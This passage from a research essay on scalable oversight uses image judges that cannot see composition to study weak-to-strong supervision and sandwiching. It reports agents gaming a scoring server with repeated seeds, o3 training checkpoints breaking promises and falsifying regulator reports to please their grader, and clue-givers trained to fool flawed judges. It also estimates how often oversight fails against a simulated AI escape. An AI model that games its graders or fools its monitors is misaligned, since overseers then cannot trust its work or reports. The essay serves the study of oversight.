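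The kind of error matters as well as the number. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with equal accuracy but different mistakes. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but improved little when it could easily reproduce them. In the extreme case, they added the weak model's answer to each question, and average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves for a simplified type of student that the best supervisor depends on which errors the student picks up, so accuracy alone cannot identify the best supervisor.

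A judge that cannot see composition accepts any picture with the right parts, so its mistakes are easy to reproduce. It may therefore be a worse teacher than an equally accurate judge whose errors are more scattered. Extra labels would not necessarily help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding examples labeled by the weaker model eventually eliminated the stronger model's advantage.

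The size of the gap matters too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the two models were closer in size. Engels measured the effect of the gap in four games where one language model had to oversee another: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a search for backdoors in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. Each model got an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, for each role in each game. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

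$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

so a deficit of 400 points leaves one chance in eleven. Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between chatbot replies, stood in for general ability. For an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 9.4% for the escape, 10.0% for backdoors, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

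These estimates allow for oversight in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Suppose the final opponent is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 400 ahead in the game, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps raise this to 25% and four raise it to 33%, but more steps lower it. The calculation treats the steps as independent. If all the overseers shared a blind spot, an error that got past one would probably get past the rest.

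Engels assumes that the opponent is more capable overall than the first overseer, since otherwise a stronger, trusted model would already be available and oversight would be unnecessary. Image judges are a counterexample, because a model can be stronger overall and still fail at a particular check. Researchers could test how much being weaker overall adds to the problem by comparing two image judges with the same overall error rate. One would be a large model that misses only composition, and the other a small model that makes all kinds of errors.

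### People can see the right answer

People can easily check an image, but they may be unable to check a plan or program they can't understand. A method could therefore succeed on images only because people noticed and corrected its failures.

Sandwiching experiments, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), deliberately use tasks that someone can check. The model is more capable than the non-experts who try to get good work out of it, but less capable than the experts who can reliably judge that work. In Cotra's example, people without medical training would try to get the best possible health advice from GPT-3 without help from doctors, and doctors would then grade the result. Without the doctors' grades, nobody could distinguish a method that worked from one that only seemed to.

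Bowman and colleagues describe the design as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are satisfied with it. The experts then grade it, and in the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, because no expert will be available to grade the model in real use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a similar design, in which an expert who takes no part in the work judges how well the result matches what a non-expert user wanted.

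The non-experts must actually lack the skill. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks and excluded one person from each for doing too well without the model. The person excluded from the exam-question task scored 84%, compared with 57% for the other four, and the person excluded from the reading task scored 89%, compared with 49%.

In the image case, the automatic judge is the non-expert and people are the experts. But image researchers often include the experts in the inner loop. Hong and colleagues, for example, used human labels to refine ArtifactReward. This is a sensible way to build a judge, but it doesn't test what a developer could achieve without those labels.

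Even indirect access to the answers can spoil the test. Wen and colleagues hid the correct labels from their agents but let them submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random seeds and picked the ones that scored best. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

One commenter on Cotra's proposal doubted that non-experts could succeed at all. A business owner who knows no law has to rely on a lawyer to draft a contract, and after centuries of practice there is still no good way to check the lawyer's work. The commenter also expected models to produce work that looked good to people without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger but thought that trying to solve it could lead to better methods.

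An image experiment could include this difficulty by making people the weak supervisors. One group of raters would see each picture for half a second, and another would have as long as they liked. Bowman and colleagues similarly gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words. The researchers would train on the hurried raters' labels and not look at the other group's labels until training was over.

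### Generators that have no model of their judge

An image generator normally receives a prompt and random noise, with no information about who or what will score the picture. Training can make it exploit a judge's errors, but it can't anticipate a check and behave well only then. The pictures a human inspects are therefore a fair sample of what it produces at other times. Language models can form beliefs about how someone will grade them, so the outputs a human inspects might not show how they behave at other times.

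Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on such beliefs. A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves just like one that follows its developer's wishes whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents about what its grader rewarded and what another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ favored a behavior $f$ and the other party $D$ favored the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed this. If $R$ is how often a copy does $f$, the measure is

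$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
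|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded much more strongly to beliefs about the grader in a task where it could falsify reports to a regulator. On harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties. These rates don't describe the released o3, which had safety training.

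Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that model. Models also recalled the invented documents less often in some tasks, so the method could underestimate the effect there.

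None of the image failures described so far required a generator to reason about its judge. Sunsets became more common and colors became over-saturated simply because training reinforced them. The image case can therefore show how much damage ordinary optimization does, but not any further damage from a system that changes its behavior when it expects to be checked.

Researchers could add a simple version of this problem to the image case. Half the training prompts would carry a tag for a judge that can assess arrangement, and the other half a tag for one that can't. Each judge would score only its own prompts. If the generator then arranged objects correctly only when the first tag was present, its good behavior would depend on a sign that the judge could check arrangement.

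A tag is much simpler than a belief. For a closer comparison, researchers could take a language model that draws by writing code, as GPT-6 Astra did in the GenOlympiad tests, and train it on invented documents. The documents might describe graders who reward putting the first object on the left and users who prefer it on the right. The researchers would then ask the model for "a cube next to a sphere", which doesn't specify which object goes on which side.

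### Flaws that nobody has listed

Researchers have known since 2022 that CLIP is poor at composition, so they can write swapped prompts and measure what it misses. The supervisors of a more capable system may not know which errors they are missing, and in that case they can't write tests for them.

In 2025, researchers used a simplified version of the word game Codenames to study ways to expose and correct such flaws. A seven-billion-parameter language model gave a one-word clue for a board of six good words and four bad ones. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words the program guessed.

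The judge was another program, which estimated this score from comparisons between the clue and the words on the board. Without flaws, it was exactly right. The researchers then gave it one of three flaws:

- It ignored two of the six good words, so it sometimes scored a clue too low.
- It ignored two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scored a clue too high.
- It considered all the bad words but halved the similarity of two of them, which also made some scores too high.

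They trained the clue-giver with reinforcement learning under three arrangements. In the first, direct scoring, the judge estimated the score on its own. In the second, the clue-giver listed the good words it was aiming for, and the judge accepted or rejected the list. The third added a critic model, trained alongside the clue-giver, which pointed out bad words that the program might guess before the listed ones. The judge then decided whether any of these objections was valid.

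In some runs, the clue-giver also had an incentive to fool the judge. It received extra reward for raising the reward the judge gave while lowering the reward a flawless judge would have given. The incentive had no effect when the two judges agreed. The table shows true scores after training.

| Arrangement | Judge's flaw | True score | True score with the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
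| Direct scoring | Ignores good words | 3.06 | 2.71 |
| Direct scoring | Ignores bad words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Direct scoring | Underrates bad words | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| List of targets | None, or ignores good words | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| List of targets | Ignores bad words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| List of targets | Underrates bad words | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| List and critic | None, or ignores good or bad words | 2.95 | 2.87 |
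| List and critic | Underrates bad words | 2.60 | 2.40 |

With direct scoring by the judge that ignored bad words, the incentive lowered the true score from 2.78 to 1.73, while the judge's own score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. Without the incentive, this judge would have looked fairly safe, because the true score was only half a point below what a flawless judge achieved. Best-of-N was even easier to corrupt. When the same judge picked the best of eight random clues, the incentive cut the true score from 2.16 to 1.12.

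The critic made up for words the judge ignored but not for words it underrated. The critic could point out a bad word, but the judge still had to compare that word with the clue, and still got the comparison wrong. This pattern follows directly from how the researchers wrote the program, so it isn't evidence that critics help in practice. The critic's job was also unusually easy because its strongest possible objection was always correct, whereas real critics can raise convincing objections to good work.

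The distinction carries over to images. A critic that points out the cube's position might help a vision-language model that overlooked it, but it would do little for a judge that can't tell "on top" from "underneath" even when directed to the right place.

The incentive is more useful for finding unknown flaws, because training rewards any error that separates the judge from a better one, including errors no one has thought of. It requires a better judge for comparison, which is available for images but not for the hardest oversight problems. Image researchers could also have one team build a flaw into a judge and a second team look for it without a hint. That would test whether ordinary checks catch a problem the checkers didn't expect.

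### An experiment with a blind judge and a sighted one

Researchers could test most of this directly by comparing two judges built on the same vision-language model. The prompts would come in sets of four, such as:

- a red cube on top of a blue sphere
- a blue cube on top of a red sphere
- a blue sphere on top of a red cube
- a red sphere on top of a blue cube

The sighted judge's score, $r(x,c)$, is the probability the model gives that image $x$ shows the requested prompt $c$. The blind judge scores the image against all four prompts and returns the highest result:

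$$r_{\mathrm{blind}}(x,c)=\max_{j\in\{1,2,3,4\}} r(x,c_j)$$

This score is the same whichever of the four prompts the user gave, so it can't show which arrangement is right. It still falls if an object or color is missing. The blind judge may score one arrangement higher, such as cubes on top, but this bias would help with some prompts and hurt with others, so it should largely cancel out over the set.

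For selection, the researchers would keep the best of 4, 16, 64 or 256 images, which corresponds to KL divergences from 0.6 to 4.5, and compare them with single images. For reward training, they would use no KL penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and record the KL divergence at the end. They would run every condition except the single images with each judge, both with and without an incentive to fool it. With 200 sets of prompts and one final image per prompt, this comes to 29 conditions and 23,200 images. That is feasible, since Kim and colleagues collected labels for even more images.

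The labelers would not know which judge had selected an image or been used to train the generator that made it. They would record whether all the objects and colors were present, and separately whether the arrangement was right. The main result would be the share of images with the right arrangement among those with all the objects and colors, which the existing search studies don't report. The margin of error for a difference between two conditions would be about five percentage points, or a little more if many images were missing objects or colors. No one would use these labels to adjust the judges or choose when to stop training.

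The incentive needs a reference judge, $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which should be a sighted model from a different family. If $r_J$ is the score from whichever judge is under test, the reward becomes

$$r_J(x,c)+\lambda\left(r_J(x,c)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,c)\right)$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.75$, and the blind judge gives 0.95 to both a correct picture and a swapped one. If the reference judge gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the correct picture gets a reward of 0.95 and the swapped one gets 1.63. Training to the optimum with a KL penalty of $\beta=1$ would roughly double the odds of a swapped picture relative to a correct one. With $\beta=0.1$, it would multiply them by more than 800. The incentive would therefore almost certainly harm arrangement with the blind judge, and the question is how strong a penalty is needed to contain that harm. With the sighted judge, the incentive serves to search for flaws that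 nobody has listed.

| Result in the human labels | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Arrangement stays level with the blind judge and improves with the sighted one | The theory holds, and the main cost of blindness is the improvement that a sighted judge would have brought |
| Arrangement gets worse as the blind judge selects from more images | The judge prefers some kind of picture in which arrangements are more often wrong |
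| Arrangement stays level under selection with the blind judge but changes under training with a KL penalty | Training on what the judge can assess has side effects on what it can't, so selection is the safer use of a blind judge |
| Without a KL penalty, the generator's most common arrangement takes over | The prediction from the simplified model of GRPO holds for a real generator |
| Neither judge improves arrangement | The generator rarely gets it right or the sighted judge is too weak, so the comparison reveals little about blindness |
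| The sighted judge's score keeps rising while human-rated accuracy falls | Passing a test on swapped pairs does not make a judge safe to optimize against |
| Accuracy with the sighted judge falls only when there is an incentive to fool it | Ordinary training missed flaws that a system with a model of its judge might exploit |

If the incentive did no harm with the sighted judge, this would be reassuring only about errors the reference judge can catch. The human labels could reveal errors that both judges miss, but the incentive would not have pushed the generator toward those errors.

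A third judge could test the effect of being weaker overall. This would be a small model with about the same overall error rate as the blind judge, but with errors spread over objects, colors, counts and positions. If people found more images that were entirely correct after training with the small judge than with the blind one, a concentrated blind spot would be the worse fault, as the weak-to-strong results suggest. If they found fewer, experiments with a strong but blind judge would understate how hard it is to supervise a system that is better at everything.
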